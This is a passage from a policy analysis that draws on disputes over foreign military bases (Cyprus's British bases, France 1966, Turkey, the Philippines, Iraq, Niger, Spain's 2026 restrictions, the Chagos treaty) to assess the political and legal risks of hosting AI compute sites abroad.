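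The Cypriot planning zones do not apply to military sites, and any land in the SBAs that the British government buys or leases becomes a military site. Britain could therefore expand a military compute site without Cypriot planning permission.

### The dispute over new antennae

Residents may object to that kind of expansion. In March 2026 Britain announced that it would install 32 new listening antennae near the Akrotiri salt lake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Mayor highlights cancer risk of antennae at British Akrotiri base* (2026). Pantelis Georgiou, the mayor of Kourion, the municipality that includes Akrotiri village, threatened to go to court.

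By July the plan looked much larger. In Cyprus Mail's *British bases ‘lied to us’ about listening antennae, mayor says* (2026), Georgiou said the bases had first told the municipality about 20 new antennae and the removal of 18 old ones, but later described two phases of 68 antennae each and a third of 31 to 34, for a total of at least 167. He said Britain wanted about 470,000 square metres of land.

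The evidence so far does not support residents' fears about radiation and cancer. Georgiou acknowledged that official readings were within legal limits and that Akrotiri's cancer rate was below the national average, but he argued that the measuring equipment was old and that the antennae might affect other villages. He also feared that the base would become a bigger military target, a reasonable concern after an Iranian-made drone hit it on March 2.

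The base authorities cited a study that found no increase in cancer, and they offered to help pay for another, according to Politis' *British Bases Address Cancer and Emissions Concerns Ahead of Akrotiri Protest*. They confirmed they would need more land. They promised to consult the owners and consider any compensation due under the law, according to Politis' *Παραμονή της διαμαρτυρίας στο Ακρωτήρι* (2026). In September villagers still complained that nobody had informed or consulted them, and they called the equipment "antennae of death", according to Cyprus Mail's *Akrotiri villagers protest planned new British listening antennae* (2026).

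Cyprus appears to have no legal veto, since the antennae are military and any land Britain acquires for them will be exempt from the planning zones. It has applied political pressure instead. The foreign minister raised the residents' concerns with British officials in July and September, and the ministry obtained technical data about the project. At a parliamentary hearing on October 7, one party leader, Nikolas Papadopoulos, raised the possibility of going to court to have the bases removed, and the foreign ministry's senior official said that Britain had not started installing the antennae and that talks were continuing (Mousas, 2026, *Οργή στη Βουλή για τις νέες κεραίες στο Ακρωτήρι*).

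## What happened to bases under host sovereignty when politics turned?

Cyprus cannot end British sovereignty over the SBAs by giving notice, but most foreign bases lack that protection. Opinio Juris' *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence* (2026) explains that most, including the American bases in the Middle East, rest on status-of-forces and defence agreements with a host government. Several of those governments have changed their minds about hosting foreign bases.

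These arrangements can fail in three ways. The host may end the agreement and tell the guest to leave. It may keep the base open but limit what the guest does there. Or the host's public may stop accepting the rules on who tries foreign personnel, even if the government is willing to keep them.

### How did six disputes end?

| Dispute | Trigger | Legal route | Time from decision to outcome | Equipment |
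|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1966–67 | De Gaulle wanted full control of French territory | France ended the agreements alone, although most required mutual consent | Forces out in under 13 months; compensation agreed after almost nine years | Americans moved or disposed of about 820,000 tons; airfields stayed |
| Turkey, 1975–78 | American arms embargo | Turkey declared the defence agreement invalid | Takeover almost at once; stations reopened after three years | Much of it stayed in place, idle |
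| Philippines, 1991–92 | Senate rejected a new treaty | Old agreement expired; the government then gave a year's notice | 14 months | Americans took the floating dry docks and left the runway and buildings |
| Iraq, 2011 | No deal on immunity | Agreement expired on its fixed date | About two months from the announcement | Americans took most of it and left bases and surplus goods |
| Philippines, 2020–21 | United States cancelled a senator's visa | 180 days' notice, suspended and then recalled | Almost 18 months; the agreement survived | No forced removal |
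| Niger, 2024 | Military government fell out with Washington | Government revoked the agreement "with immediate effect" | Six months | Americans took weapons and sensitive equipment and left buildings |

The six cases in the table were all chosen because a dispute occurred, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. *Access Granted*, a study by the American research institute RAND of political challenges to American bases from 1945 to 2014, found that challenges to the peacetime presence peaked late in the Cold War and then declined. It also found that hosts approved 90% of formal American requests to use their territory for a particular operation. That figure probably overstates hosts' willingness, because the United States may not ask when it expects a refusal.

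RAND also found that hosts that mainly wanted payment were the most likely to restrict or end the American presence, while those whose political elites strongly supported the relationship with the United States were the least likely. If the same pattern holds for compute sites, a country that accepts one mainly for the rent would be a risky host.

### France: a good legal case and a one-year deadline

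The United States had unusually strong legal protection in France. Its April 12, 1966 reply to the French government, reprinted in CVCE's *Response from the U.S. Government to the Aide-mémoire of the French Government* (2012), lists four agreements covering air bases, a depot, a headquarters and a pipeline. Each was to last as long as the North Atlantic Treaty unless both governments agreed to end it sooner. Under a fifth agreement, on a supply network for the US Army, if the two sides could not agree on changes within a year, either could end it a year after that.

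France could have ended all five by leaving the treaty, which members could do from 1969 on a year's notice. But President de Gaulle wanted France to stay in the alliance without the bases. He told President Johnson in a letter of March 7, 1966 (in *Documents on French withdrawal from NATO*), that France expected to remain a party to the treaty. De Gaulle argued that the world had changed since 1949 and no longer justified the military arrangements. Later that month his government proposed that the Americans finish leaving by April 1, 1967.

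International law lets a state end a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions, and the US government did not accept that France could act alone. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the French ambassador in May that Washington had never questioned French sovereignty and was willing to leave. But "a proper respect for international agreements" meant it could not accept a unilateral denunciation, according to the U.S. State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*.

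The Americans proposed using the fifth agreement's two-year procedure for all five agreements, but France declined. In the *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, Ambassador Charles Bohlen reported telling the French foreign minister that France was violating the agreements and that closing the bases in a year was physically impossible. The minister replied that France was not denouncing the agreements and that the date was open to discussion. President Johnson then reportedly ordered the move to be finished by the end of March 1967 anyway.

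#### The move

The Army and Air Force met the deadline. They had to evacuate some 190 installations and move about 70,000 people and more than 800,000 tons of supplies, according to *Movement Of American Forces From France* (1968), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. GAO called the move generally effective but found that the services had lost control of large quantities of weapons, ammunition and medical supplies. A computer program error alone affected $107 million worth of Army stock. The Army had located $32 million worth by the time of the audit and thought finding the rest might take five years.

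Late decisions made this worse. The Army did not get permission to open a general depot at Burtonwood in England until December 1966, less than four months before the deadline. French employees had largely run the depots and kept the stock records, and most chose not to move to Germany. About 19,000 French employees lost their jobs, according to *U.S. Military Out Of France* (The Press, 1967).

A compute site would have much less to move than a military base, but losing track of one item could matter more. An army can replace a missing crate of gun barrels, but replacing a missing drive does not undo the loss of the model weights on it. The controlling state would need an accurate inventory before any dispute began, and should not rely entirely on local employees who might be about to lose their jobs.

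#### The bill

The United States claimed $378 million from France in January 1969. Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, explained the calculation in the Senate Finance Committee's *Settlement for "FRELOC" Debt* (1975). About $276 million was for losing the use of buildings and other facilities, and $102 million was for moving out. For each facility, officials assumed a useful life of 20 years and claimed the unused part:

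Claim = original cost × (years of useful life left after 1966 ÷ 20) × an adjustment for higher construction costs

They then deducted the value of related equipment that they had sold to France or removed. They did not also claim the cost of replacement buildings, because that would have counted the same loss twice.

For years, France showed no interest in discussing the claim. The two presidents settled it in December 1974 for $100 million, about 26 percent of the amount claimed. The American embassy had advised that this was "probably about the best that we can expect", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 27772 From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*. The United States had also promised its allies slightly over a third of the net proceeds, because they had agreed to cover up to $96 million of its moving costs.

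Suppose a controlling state spends €1 billion on a compute site's building and power supply, and the host evicts it after five years. If construction costs had not changed, the American method would give a claim of €750 million. A settlement at the French rate would yield about €200 million, perhaps years later. A coalition could copy the cost-sharing arrangement and agree in advance how its members would divide the loss.

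### Turkey: the host stays in charge and the machines stay put

Turkey used American weapons when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and the US Congress responded with an arms embargo that took effect in February 1975. In July the House of Representatives voted against easing it. Turkey then declared its 1969 defence agreement with the United States invalid and took control of the American installations on its territory, although it let NATO work continue at Incirlik air base.

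The installations included listening posts that followed Soviet missile tests. The Americans had to stop collecting signals there, but Turkey did not expel them all, and much of the equipment stayed in place. The United States lost information that helped it check Soviet compliance with arms-control agreements, while Turkish forces ran short of American spare parts. Congress voted to lift the embargo in 1978, and the stations reopened that October. The two governments signed a new defence agreement in 1980.

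This kind of takeover could be worse for a compute site than eviction. The host could put guards in the control room, order the operators to stop work, and refuse to let anyone remove the servers. A dispute as long as Turkey's would use up at least half of the chips' useful life, and the disks would remain in a building the host controlled. Encrypting the weights and keeping the keys in the controlling state would reduce the risk of theft but would not get the chips back.

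### The Philippines and Niger: what notice is worth

The 1947 agreement on American bases in the Philippines was due to expire in September 1991. President Corazon Aquino's government negotiated a treaty to keep the naval base at Subic Bay for another ten years, with American aid of about $203 million a year. But the constitution required the Senate's approval, and on September 16 the Senate rejected the treaty by 12 votes to 11. Talks on a slower withdrawal failed, and in December the government gave the United States a year to leave. The last American forces left Subic in November 1992. They had already given up Clark Air Base after a volcanic eruption covered it in ash.

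Aquino had wanted the Americans to stay. A controlling state should therefore find out who must approve a compute-site agreement and any extension, because the officials who negotiate it may not have the final word.

Unlike the first Philippine dispute, the second left the agreement in place. In February 2020 President Rodrigo Duterte gave 180 days' notice to end the Visiting Forces Agreement, the country's SOFA with the United States, after Washington cancelled the visa of a senator who was his ally. He suspended the notice before it took effect, extended the suspension and withdrew the notice in July 2021. The notice period gave his government time to reconsider, which it had reason to do because of tension with China in the South China Sea.

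In March 2024, Niger's military government, which had seized power in 2023, announced that it was ending its military agreement with the United States with immediate effect and called the American presence illegal. About 1,000 American personnel were in the country, and the United States had spent more than $100 million on a drone base near Agadez. The two sides negotiated a withdrawal by September 15, which the Americans completed on time. While American troops were still using an airbase in the capital, Russian military trainers moved into a separate building there.

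Six months would usually be long enough to delete the weights and ship out the chips from a compute site. But a rival state's personnel could arrive before the controlling state had finished, as the Russians did in Niger. An agreement could require the host to keep third parties off the site until the controlling state had left, though a government that had just revoked the agreement might ignore that clause too.

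### When the public rejects the jurisdiction rules

Iraq's agreement with the United States had an end date, so Iraq did not have to break it to make American forces leave. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iraq Withdrawal/Status of Forces Agreement*, the agreement took effect in January 2009 for three years and required all American forces to leave by December 31, 2011. Either side could cancel it on one year's notice. It also recognised Iraq's right to ask the forces to leave at any time, so the notice period did not guarantee that they could stay for another year.

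The jurisdiction rules favored American troops. Iraq could try them only for "grave premeditated felonies" committed off duty and outside agreed areas, and only after a joint committee had listed the crimes and agreed on procedures. American authorities had the final say on whether someone had been on duty. The agreement required the two governments to review these rules every six months.

Contractors did much worse, partly because of a shooting that happened while an order from the occupation authorities gave them immunity from Iraqi courts. In September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American security company, opened fire in a Baghdad square and killed 17 Iraqis, according to Iraqi investigators. Public anger made it very difficult for an Iraqi government to grant such immunity again.

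By 2011 the American and Iraqi governments were both interested in keeping a few thousand American troops in Iraq, mainly as trainers. The United States wanted the Iraqi parliament to approve legal immunity for them. Iraq's political leaders accepted the idea of trainers but refused the immunity. In October President Obama announced that all American troops would leave by the end of the year, and the last crossed into Kuwait on December 18. Immunity may not have been the only obstacle, since many people in both countries wanted the troops to leave.

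American troops returned to Iraq in 2014 to help fight the Islamic State group. Their legal protection had seemed an insoluble problem three years earlier, but the Iraqi government now needed help urgently, and Washington accepted assurances in a diplomatic note, without a vote in parliament.

#### How Japan and Germany kept their agreements

Other SOFAs have survived serious public anger because the two governments changed how the agreements worked. Japan's survived the 1995 Okinawa rape case, which led to the change in custody practice. In 2016 a former US Marine who worked for a contractor on an American base in Okinawa murdered a 20-year-old woman. In January 2017 the two governments signed a supplementary agreement that narrowed the civilian component, so that fewer contractors would have SOFA status.

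South Korea had a similar crisis over official duty. In June 2002 an American armoured vehicle killed two 13-year-old girls on a road north of Seoul. The soldiers had been on duty, so the United States kept jurisdiction, and American courts-martial acquitted both. Huge protests followed, and the governments improved cooperation on investigations but kept the agreement. Germany made larger changes in 1993, when it applied more of its own law to the bases.

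These arrangements have lasted despite short notice periods. Since 1970 either Japan or the United States has been able to end their security treaty on a year's notice, which would also end Japan's SOFA, and neither has done so. Since 1990 Germany has been able to give two years' notice to end the convention that allows foreign forces on its territory. But these agreements are examples of survival and the six in the table are examples of dispute, so neither group can be used to estimate a success rate.

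A compute-site agreement could copy Japan's use of a joint committee and supplementary agreements. If a safety failure killed a local worker, for example, the two governments could tighten the definition of official duties without reopening the whole treaty. This would work only if the controlling state were willing to give up some of its privileges before the host country's public demanded that it leave.

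### Which hosts limited the use of their bases in 2026?

A host can keep a base open and still refuse a particular use of it. Two of the old French agreements required France's approval for flights that neither served NATO missions nor supported American forces in Europe. The American and Israeli war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, tested rules like these in several countries.

#### Spain

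Spain imposed the broadest restrictions in Europe. It refused to let American forces use Rota and Morón, two bases in southern Spain, for the war with Iran. The foreign minister said Spain would not authorise anything outside its agreement with the United States or inconsistent with the UN Charter, according to The News' *Spain says US not using bases for Iran operations* (2026). That 1988 agreement treats both sites as Spanish bases for shared use. The United States needs Spain's express permission in advance to use them for offensive operations outside the NATO area, according to a commentary in Agenda Pública (2026).

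The agreement gave Spain the power to refuse, and its view that the war was illegal gave it a reason to do so. The government rejected every flight plan connected with the operation, including those of refuelling aircraft, but allowed routine American activity to continue, according to Spain in English (2026). By the end of March it had also closed Spanish airspace to flights taking part in the war, according to El Día's *España cierra su espacio aéreo a aviones de EE.UU* (2026).

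President Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain and said of the base, "We could just fly in and use it", according to OPB's *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain* (2026). American forces apparently did not try this. Some of their aircraft moved to Germany and France, according to Hvylya's *Starmer reversed course, Spain refused*, which cites reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

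The Spanish government held its position. In June its defence minister said Spain would never support military action without the backing of international law, according to ABC Color's *Robles responde a EE.UU. que España nunca apoyará guerra sin aval* (2026). In July Washington was still expressing disappointment over the bases and Spain's defence spending. It was considering giving priority in military contracts and political access to the allies that raised their spending most, according to Libertad Digital's *EEUU sigue "decepcionado" con España por el gasto en Defensa* (2026).

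#### Italy and France

Italy's refusal was narrower. In late March it denied some American military aircraft permission to land at Sigonella, an air base in Sicily, on their way to the Middle East. Washington had not asked for prior authorisation, according to sources quoted in Arab News' *Italy refuses US aircraft use of Sicily base for Mideast operations* (2026). The Italian air force reportedly learned of the plan when the bombers were already in the air.

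The Italian government said that its treaty with the United States covered normal operations but that parliament would have to approve any use of the bases for military missions, according to Adnkronos' *Mideast* (2026). Defence minister Guido Crosetto denied that Italy had suspended American use of the bases. In a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Italy refused US war planes access to airbase* (2026), he described the refusal as an application of existing agreements.

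DW reports that France also refused to let American aircraft use its bases or airspace to attack Iran. France seems to have accepted some of the aircraft that left Spain, so its restrictions were probably less strict than Spain's. Most American bases in Europe continued to support the war.

#### Britain

Before the war, Britain refused to let the United States strike Iran from Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean, or from an air base in England because of legal and policy concerns, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump’s Iran war widens, forcing reluctant allies to choose*. On March 1, after Iran began retaliating across the region, Prime Minister Keir Starmer allowed the United States to use Diego Garcia and RAF Fairford, in Gloucestershire, for "defensive" strikes on Iranian missiles and drones.

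Britain's legal position depended on the purpose of each operation. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* (2026) explains that Britain argued it could use or support force to defend itself and regional allies that had asked for help, but would not join offensive action. On March 20 the government extended its permission to cover operations against Iranian missile sites that were being used to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate* (2026). Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) warns that this reasoning makes it harder to separate lawful self-defence from an unlawful war. RAND found that hosts in earlier conflicts also often revised the terms after first granting limited access.

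#### The Gulf states

The Gulf states announced before the war that the United States could not use their territory to attack Iran, and Saudi Arabia gave Iran the same assurance directly. War on the Rocks contrasts those public statements with what happened and argues that host consent is becoming a weaker barrier to American operations. Iran attacked several Gulf states despite their assurances. Gause (2026) writes in *American Bases in the Gulf* that some of their citizens now feel the bases drew them into a war they had no say in starting.

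International law makes it hard for a host to stay neutral when it depends on foreign forces for its defence. As Opinio Juris' *Gulf States and Iran* (2026) points out, a neutral country would have to close a warring state's bases and intern its forces, which is hardly practical for such a host. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality also stops a state at war from using certain installations it built on neutral land before the war (Lawfare, 2026).

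That rule was written in 1907 for wireless stations and other equipment for communicating with armed forces. It covers only installations that serve purely military purposes and are not open for public messages. A compute site that sent target lists to troops might qualify. If it also served commercial customers, the controlling state could argue that the rule did not apply.

#### Could a host impose the same limits on a compute site?

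The host would have good reasons to try. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory for an act of aggression against a third state. If a foreign state used the compute site to help plan an illegal war, the host could therefore face legal claims as well as missile attacks. The host could copy the Spanish agreement and require its permission for any use of the site in offensive operations, while allowing routine work to continue.

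Enforcing this clause would be much harder at a compute site than at an airfield. Aircraft need flight plans and landing slots, and Italy could turn the bombers away because it learned they were coming. A compute site's work is as hard to observe from outside as Pine Gap's, so the clause would have to give the host some way to learn what type of work the site was doing. The controlling state would also need somewhere else to run the work if the host refused, just as the American aircraft in Spain needed other airfields.

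### What protected the guest in practice?

Legal terms helped mostly when the host was willing to follow them. France ignored a mutual-consent rule and Niger ignored the notice requirement, while the Philippines followed its 180-day clause and later reversed its decision. A long notice period is still worth asking for because a new data centre can take years to build. With only a year's notice, a controlling state could lose its computing capacity long before a replacement was ready.

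Money was less reliable. The aid offered for Subic did not win over enough Philippine senators, and thousands of French jobs did not change de Gaulle's mind. According to Yeo's *The Politics of Overseas Military Bases*, the United States offered Turkey a $6 billion aid package in early 2003 in return for help with the invasion of Iraq. Tens of thousands protested against the war, and that March the Turkish parliament failed to approve the American deployment. Compensation is also hard to collect afterwards, as the French claim showed.

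Mutual dependence did more to bring governments back to an agreement. Turkey needed American weapons, and the United States needed the listening posts. The Philippines wanted an ally against China, and Iraq wanted help against the Islamic State. A compute site could create a similar interest if the host received a share of its computing capacity or depended on the models run there. But the controlling state could then cut off the host's access, and the host might look for another supplier.

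Even a dependent host can refuse some uses of a base. RAND found that a permanent base did not make the host government more likely to approve a particular operation. Governments were more willing when they had their own reasons to support the operation or could present it as legitimate at home. A host could therefore stay on good terms with the controlling state for decades and still deny it use of the site during a war.

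Unlike an airbase, a compute site has most of its capital cost in equipment that a lorry can carry away. The Americans in France left behind much of NATO's fixed infrastructure, including 46 new airfields and 1,200 miles of pipeline, according to Time's *France Adieu*. The agreement for a compute site should give the controlling state an explicit right to remove the chips and servers, even during a dispute, though that state would still need another building with enough electricity to run them.

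## How have foreign enclaves fared when the host disputed them?

Cyprus cannot give notice to end British rule in Akrotiri and Dhekelia. Mauritius and Cuba face a similar problem at Diego Garcia and Guantánamo Bay, where a foreign state also holds land that the neighbouring government says is or should be its own. Mauritius and Cuba have objected for decades, whereas Cyprus has largely refrained from challenging the legality of the British areas, though its president now wants Britain to leave. Foreign forces remain in all three places.

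| | Akrotiri and Dhekelia | Diego Garcia | Guantánamo Bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling state | Britain | Britain, with a joint British-American base | United States |
| Sovereignty | Britain | Britain in practice, but Mauritius claims it | Cuba |
| End date | None | None, unless a 2025 treaty takes effect | None without American agreement |
| Host's main means of pressure | Politics and public protest | International courts and the UN | Cutting off water and refusing rent |

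### How did the base areas get through 1974?

In July 1974, Greek and Greek Cypriot officers overthrew President Makarios with the backing of the military government in Athens. Makarios escaped to Akrotiri, and the Royal Air Force flew him out of the country. Turkey invaded five days after the coup, and by mid-August its army held more than a third of the island.

Turkish troops advanced to the edge of Dhekelia but left both base areas under British control. Turkey had good reason to stop, since it had promised in a 1960 treaty with Greece and Britain to respect the areas' integrity (Hadjigeorgiou, 2022, *Decolonizing Cyprus 60 Years after Independence*), and attacking them would have meant attacking a NATO ally. Thousands of Cypriots from both communities took shelter in the base areas.

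Britain came closer to leaving by choice, when ministers considered giving up the areas to save money in a defence review that year. The United States urged Britain to stay, and it reduced its forces there instead.

After the Turkish invasion of 1974, the Republic of Cyprus wanted British help in reuniting the island, so it had a strong reason not to quarrel about the bases. British politicians had already seen how the island's divisions helped them. In 1970 the minister Julian Amery wrote that as long as Greeks and Turks were at odds, "we have little to worry about in terms of our tenure". After a 2001 decision to put up antennae led to rare violence by Akrotiri residents, President Glafkos Clerides still refused to raise the future of the bases, explaining that Cyprus "does not have the luxury of opening new fronts".

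### Has Britain ever offered to give land back?

Britain would have given up about half of its base areas in Cyprus under the Annan Plan, a United Nations proposal to reunite the island. That figure comes from *Akrotiri & Dhekelia*, published by FOTBOT, a group that supports Britain's overseas territories.

Both communities had to approve the plan in referendums in April 2004. About 65% of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted it, but about 76% of Greek Cypriots rejected it, so Britain kept all the land. The vote is poor evidence of what Greek Cypriots thought about the bases, because many objected to other parts of the plan, including the number of Turkish troops that could stay.

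Britain made its offer conditional on a wider settlement. A controlling state with sovereignty over a compute site could also set conditions, for example by offering unused land around the servers in return for a guaranteed power supply. It would have to plan the site so that it could give up that land without losing a substation or a cable route.

### What changed after the drone strike?

Minutes after midnight on March 2, 2026, an Iranian-made Shahed drone hit a hangar at RAF Akrotiri. The damage was slight, and defenders later intercepted two more drones, according to Arab News' *Britain says Cyprus base will not be part of UK-US self-defense deal* (2026).

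The Cypriot government was angry about how Britain handled the attack. Sirens warned people on the base, but two senior Cypriot officials said Britain gave their government no warning, despite a village of about 1,000 people nearby. Associated Press' *What to know about Cypriot calls for 'frank' talks over future* (2026) explains that Cypriot governments have long expected Britain to tell them about military action from the bases, but that this is generally considered a courtesy.

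Britain's plans for the bases also caused confusion. On March 1, Prime Minister Keir Starmer allowed the United States to use British bases for strikes, and officials specified only later that he did not mean the ones in Cyprus.

Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak said Cyprus was "only a target because of our sovereign bases there", according to Cyprus Mail's *Future of British bases in Cyprus not in question* (2026). Cypriot foreign minister Constantinos Kombos said his government had consistently warned that this could happen.

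#### Cyprus asks for talks

At a European Union summit on March 20, President Nikos Christodoulides called the bases a "colonial consequence" and asked for a frank discussion about their future. EU leaders said they were ready to assist. Cypriot officials told the Associated Press that they wanted to proceed step by step, starting with more information about what the bases were doing. They were not asking to abolish the bases at that point.

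By March 26, Christodoulides had said that Cyprus had opened the discussion, according to The Star's *Cyprus has opened discussion with UK over its bases, president says* (2026). The next day, the defence minister Al Carns told the British parliament that his ministry had received no invitation to discuss sovereignty, according to Parallel Parliament. Both statements could be true, since Christodoulides may have approached another part of the British government or asked to discuss issues other than sovereignty.

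In April, Carns called the areas' legal status "rock solid" and "non-negotiable", according to Cyprus Mail's *British bases status not up for negotiation minister says* (2026). But Britain had already made some concessions on how it would use the bases. On March 21, Starmer's office said Akrotiri would not be part of Britain's agreement with the United States. The Cypriot government said Starmer had also promised not to use the bases for any offensive operation.

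That promise gave Cyprus much of what Spain had got from its written agreement with the United States, but a later British government could withdraw it. Politis' *Cyprus Seeks Assurances Over Use of UK Bases Amid Farage Concerns*, citing Politico, reports that Cyprus wanted firmer guarantees. One concern was that a government led by Nigel Farage, who had initially supported using the bases in the war, might launch strikes from Cyprus on its own.

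#### The state of the talks

Cleaver (2026) reported in July that the Cypriot government had pressed the issue less strongly since April. That month, according to CBN's *Cyprus UK strategic dialogue upgraded foreign minister says concluding London visit*, Cyprus and the UK agreed that ministers would hold the next round of their "strategic dialogue", which covers their relations in general. By September they expected to hold it towards the end of the year.

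According to CBN, Kombos also wanted an "institutionalised, structured dialogue" about the bases themselves and was waiting for a start date. Later in September, Christodoulides met Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor. Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides tells Burnham to give Republic of Cyprus ‘serious consideration’* (2026) reports that he asked Burnham to consider Cyprus's relations with its neighbours when deciding how to use the bases.

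Christodoulides became more direct in November, when he told The Observer, a British newspaper, that "we must end this colonial legacy". He also said Britain had not ruled out discussing the matter, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides* (2026). On December 1, at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, he repeated his call for Britain to withdraw the bases but would not say publicly what Cyprus would seek in negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Cypriot president reiterates call for withdrawal of British bases* (2026). Britain still says the areas' status is not open to change, and there is no sign that it has begun negotiating over sovereignty.

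At the same event, Christodoulides said that Cyprus was ready to join NATO once political conditions allowed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides* (2026). Membership might offer Britain another way to stay, because the NATO SOFA would then cover its forces on Cypriot soil. But every existing member would have to approve, including Turkey, which does not recognise the republic.

### Diego Garcia: what happened after Britain lost in court?

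Cypriot officials have not ruled out seeking terms like those Britain negotiated with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. In 1965 Britain detached the islands from Mauritius, then a British colony, and made the largest, Diego Garcia, available to the United States for a joint base. Britain removed some 2,000 islanders. According to a British document that judges later quoted, the aim of a meeting with the Mauritian premier was to "frighten him with hope": he would hope for independence and fear losing it if he objected to the detachment. Mauritius became independent in 1968.

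Mauritius began to question the legality of the Chagos Archipelago's detachment in 1980. Its breakthrough came in 2017, when the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which, unlike a judgment, does not bind governments. Cyprus was the only European country to vote for the request.

The court gave its opinion in February 2019. Its reasoning depended on self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own political status:

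- By December 1960 at the latest, self-determination was part of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally.
- The right covered the whole territory of a colony, so the colonial power could not simply keep a piece.
- Detaching part of a colony was lawful only if it reflected the "free and genuine will" of the people.
- Judges had to examine that consent with "heightened scrutiny" because the colony was under the other side's authority.

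The court concluded that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and had to end its administration of the islands. Britain stressed that the opinion was only advisory, but the loss began to affect Britain in other courts. In 2021 a tribunal hearing a maritime dispute between Mauritius and the Maldives treated the opinion as having settled the islands' status.

#### The lease-back

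Britain opened negotiations with Mauritius in 2022. A British minister later told Parliament that there had been "no legal certainty for future operations" at the Diego Garcia base, according to Parallel Parliament's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026). The two countries signed a treaty in May 2025.

Under the treaty, Mauritius would gain sovereignty over all the islands, and Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for at least 99 years. Britain would pay an average of £101 million a year, or about £10 billion in all. Mauritius could end the agreement early only in narrow circumstances, such as if Britain failed to pay.

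This kind of lease-back would suit a compute site better than an airbase. A navy may want a harbour indefinitely, but AI chips last only a few years, and even the building might be obsolete after 30 years. A controlling state could therefore give the host sovereignty from the beginning and lose little, as long as the lease was hard to end and gave the controlling state control of the servers.

#### The American obstacle

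Britain needed to pass a law before it could ratify the Chagos treaty. It also wanted to amend a 1966 agreement with the United States, which provided for the islands to stay under British sovereignty. Conservatives in the House of Lords argued that ratifying the treaty without that amendment would breach the agreement. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) replied that they had misread the agreement's intent and context.

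President Trump called the transfer of the Chagos Islands to Mauritius a "big mistake" and later gave it qualified support. But his government never exchanged the letters needed to amend the 1966 agreement, and in April 2026 Britain dropped the bill, according to The News' *Mauritius vows to decolonise Chagos Islands after Starmer shelves handover*.

British officials said they had run out of time but had not entirely abandoned the treaty, according to the BBC, as quoted by China Daily (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Chagos climb down calls for a new plan* treats the treaty as abandoned. By June, Mauritius was threatening legal action because the delay was affecting its budget plans, according to *US pressure halts UK transfer of Chagos to Mauritius* (2026). As of late 2026, the treaty still appears unratified. Britain governs the islands and pays no rent, and the American base operates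 as before.

A coalition compute site could run into the same obstacle. Suppose the site were in Dhekelia and Britain had promised an ally that the land would stay British. If Britain later wanted to settle its dispute with Cyprus by transferring sovereignty, the ally could object, even if it would keep full access to its servers. The coalition's members could avoid this by agreeing in advance that the host country, in this case Cyprus, may gain sovereignty as long as their rights at the site continue.

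### Could Cyprus make the same legal case?

According to Politis' *Chagos Case Reopens Debate on British Bases in Cyprus*, speakers at a Cyprus Bar Association event on June 25, 2026 agreed that the Chagos opinion does not automatically change the status of the British base areas, but they thought it gave Cyprus stronger arguments. Christina Hioureas, who had worked on Mauritius's case, stressed that a small state has to follow a court victory with years of diplomacy.

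#### Did Cypriots consent?

Britain can point to more consent in Cyprus than it had in Mauritius. Makarios and Fazil Küçük signed the 1960 treaty and said Cyprus would not demand that Britain cede the base areas. They had accepted the main terms in London in February 1959, ten months before a presidential election. Makarios then won 67% of the Greek Cypriot vote, and Küçük ran unopposed. Britain also did not expel the people living in the base areas.

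Hadjigeorgiou argues that this consent was not free. As early as July 1957, Britain told the United States that it would accept no solution for Cyprus without military facilities under British sovereignty. Greece and Turkey then negotiated the outline of independence in Zurich with no Cypriots present. When Makarios and his advisers first read it, they rejected it by 25 votes to 2. They were told they could not renegotiate it, and Makarios signed three days later.

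The election is also weaker evidence than it seems. Some members of the Communist Party opposed the agreements, but Britain lifted its ban on the party only nine days before the vote, and no candidate campaigned against the bases. In April 1960, the British cabinet told a minister to warn Makarios that Britain would break off the talks unless he accepted a proposal on the areas' size. ELDH's *Lawyers statement against the British military bases in Cyprus* (2026), a joint statement by European and Cypriot lawyers, describes the bases as "the price of independence".

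Cyprus has to explain why Makarios's main objections in London concerned Turkish troops and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president's veto. He may have cared less about the bases than about how the republic would work. But a court applying heightened scrutiny would probably ask whether he could have refused the bases and still obtained independence, and the British records suggest that he could not.

#### Did the right exist in time?

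The Chagos judges relied mainly on a General Assembly resolution of December 14, 1960, four months after Cyprus became independent. Britain could therefore argue that the right to self-determination did not yet bind it when Cyprus became independent.

Cyprus could reply that the resolution confirmed an existing right. Hadjigeorgiou suggests 1957 as an earlier date, because the General Assembly voted that year by 65 to none, with 13 abstentions, to call on colonial powers to promote self-determination. The British cabinet had also agreed in 1956 to announce that it accepted the principle for Cyprus. She acknowledges that a precise moment before 1960 is difficult to identify, and this may be the hardest part of the case to prove.

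#### Has Cyprus accepted the areas since?

Britain could also invoke estoppel, which prevents a state from reversing a position that another state has relied on. Cyprus has made several agreements with Britain about the areas, including the 2014 arrangement on development. These are better evidence of free consent than the 1960 treaty because Cyprus was already independent when it made them.

To succeed, Britain would have to show that authorised Cypriot officials took a clear and consistent position, that Britain relied on that position to its detriment, and that it was entitled to rely on it. Hadjigeorgiou doubts that Britain lost anything, because the later agreements let it leave much of the areas' administration to Cyprus.

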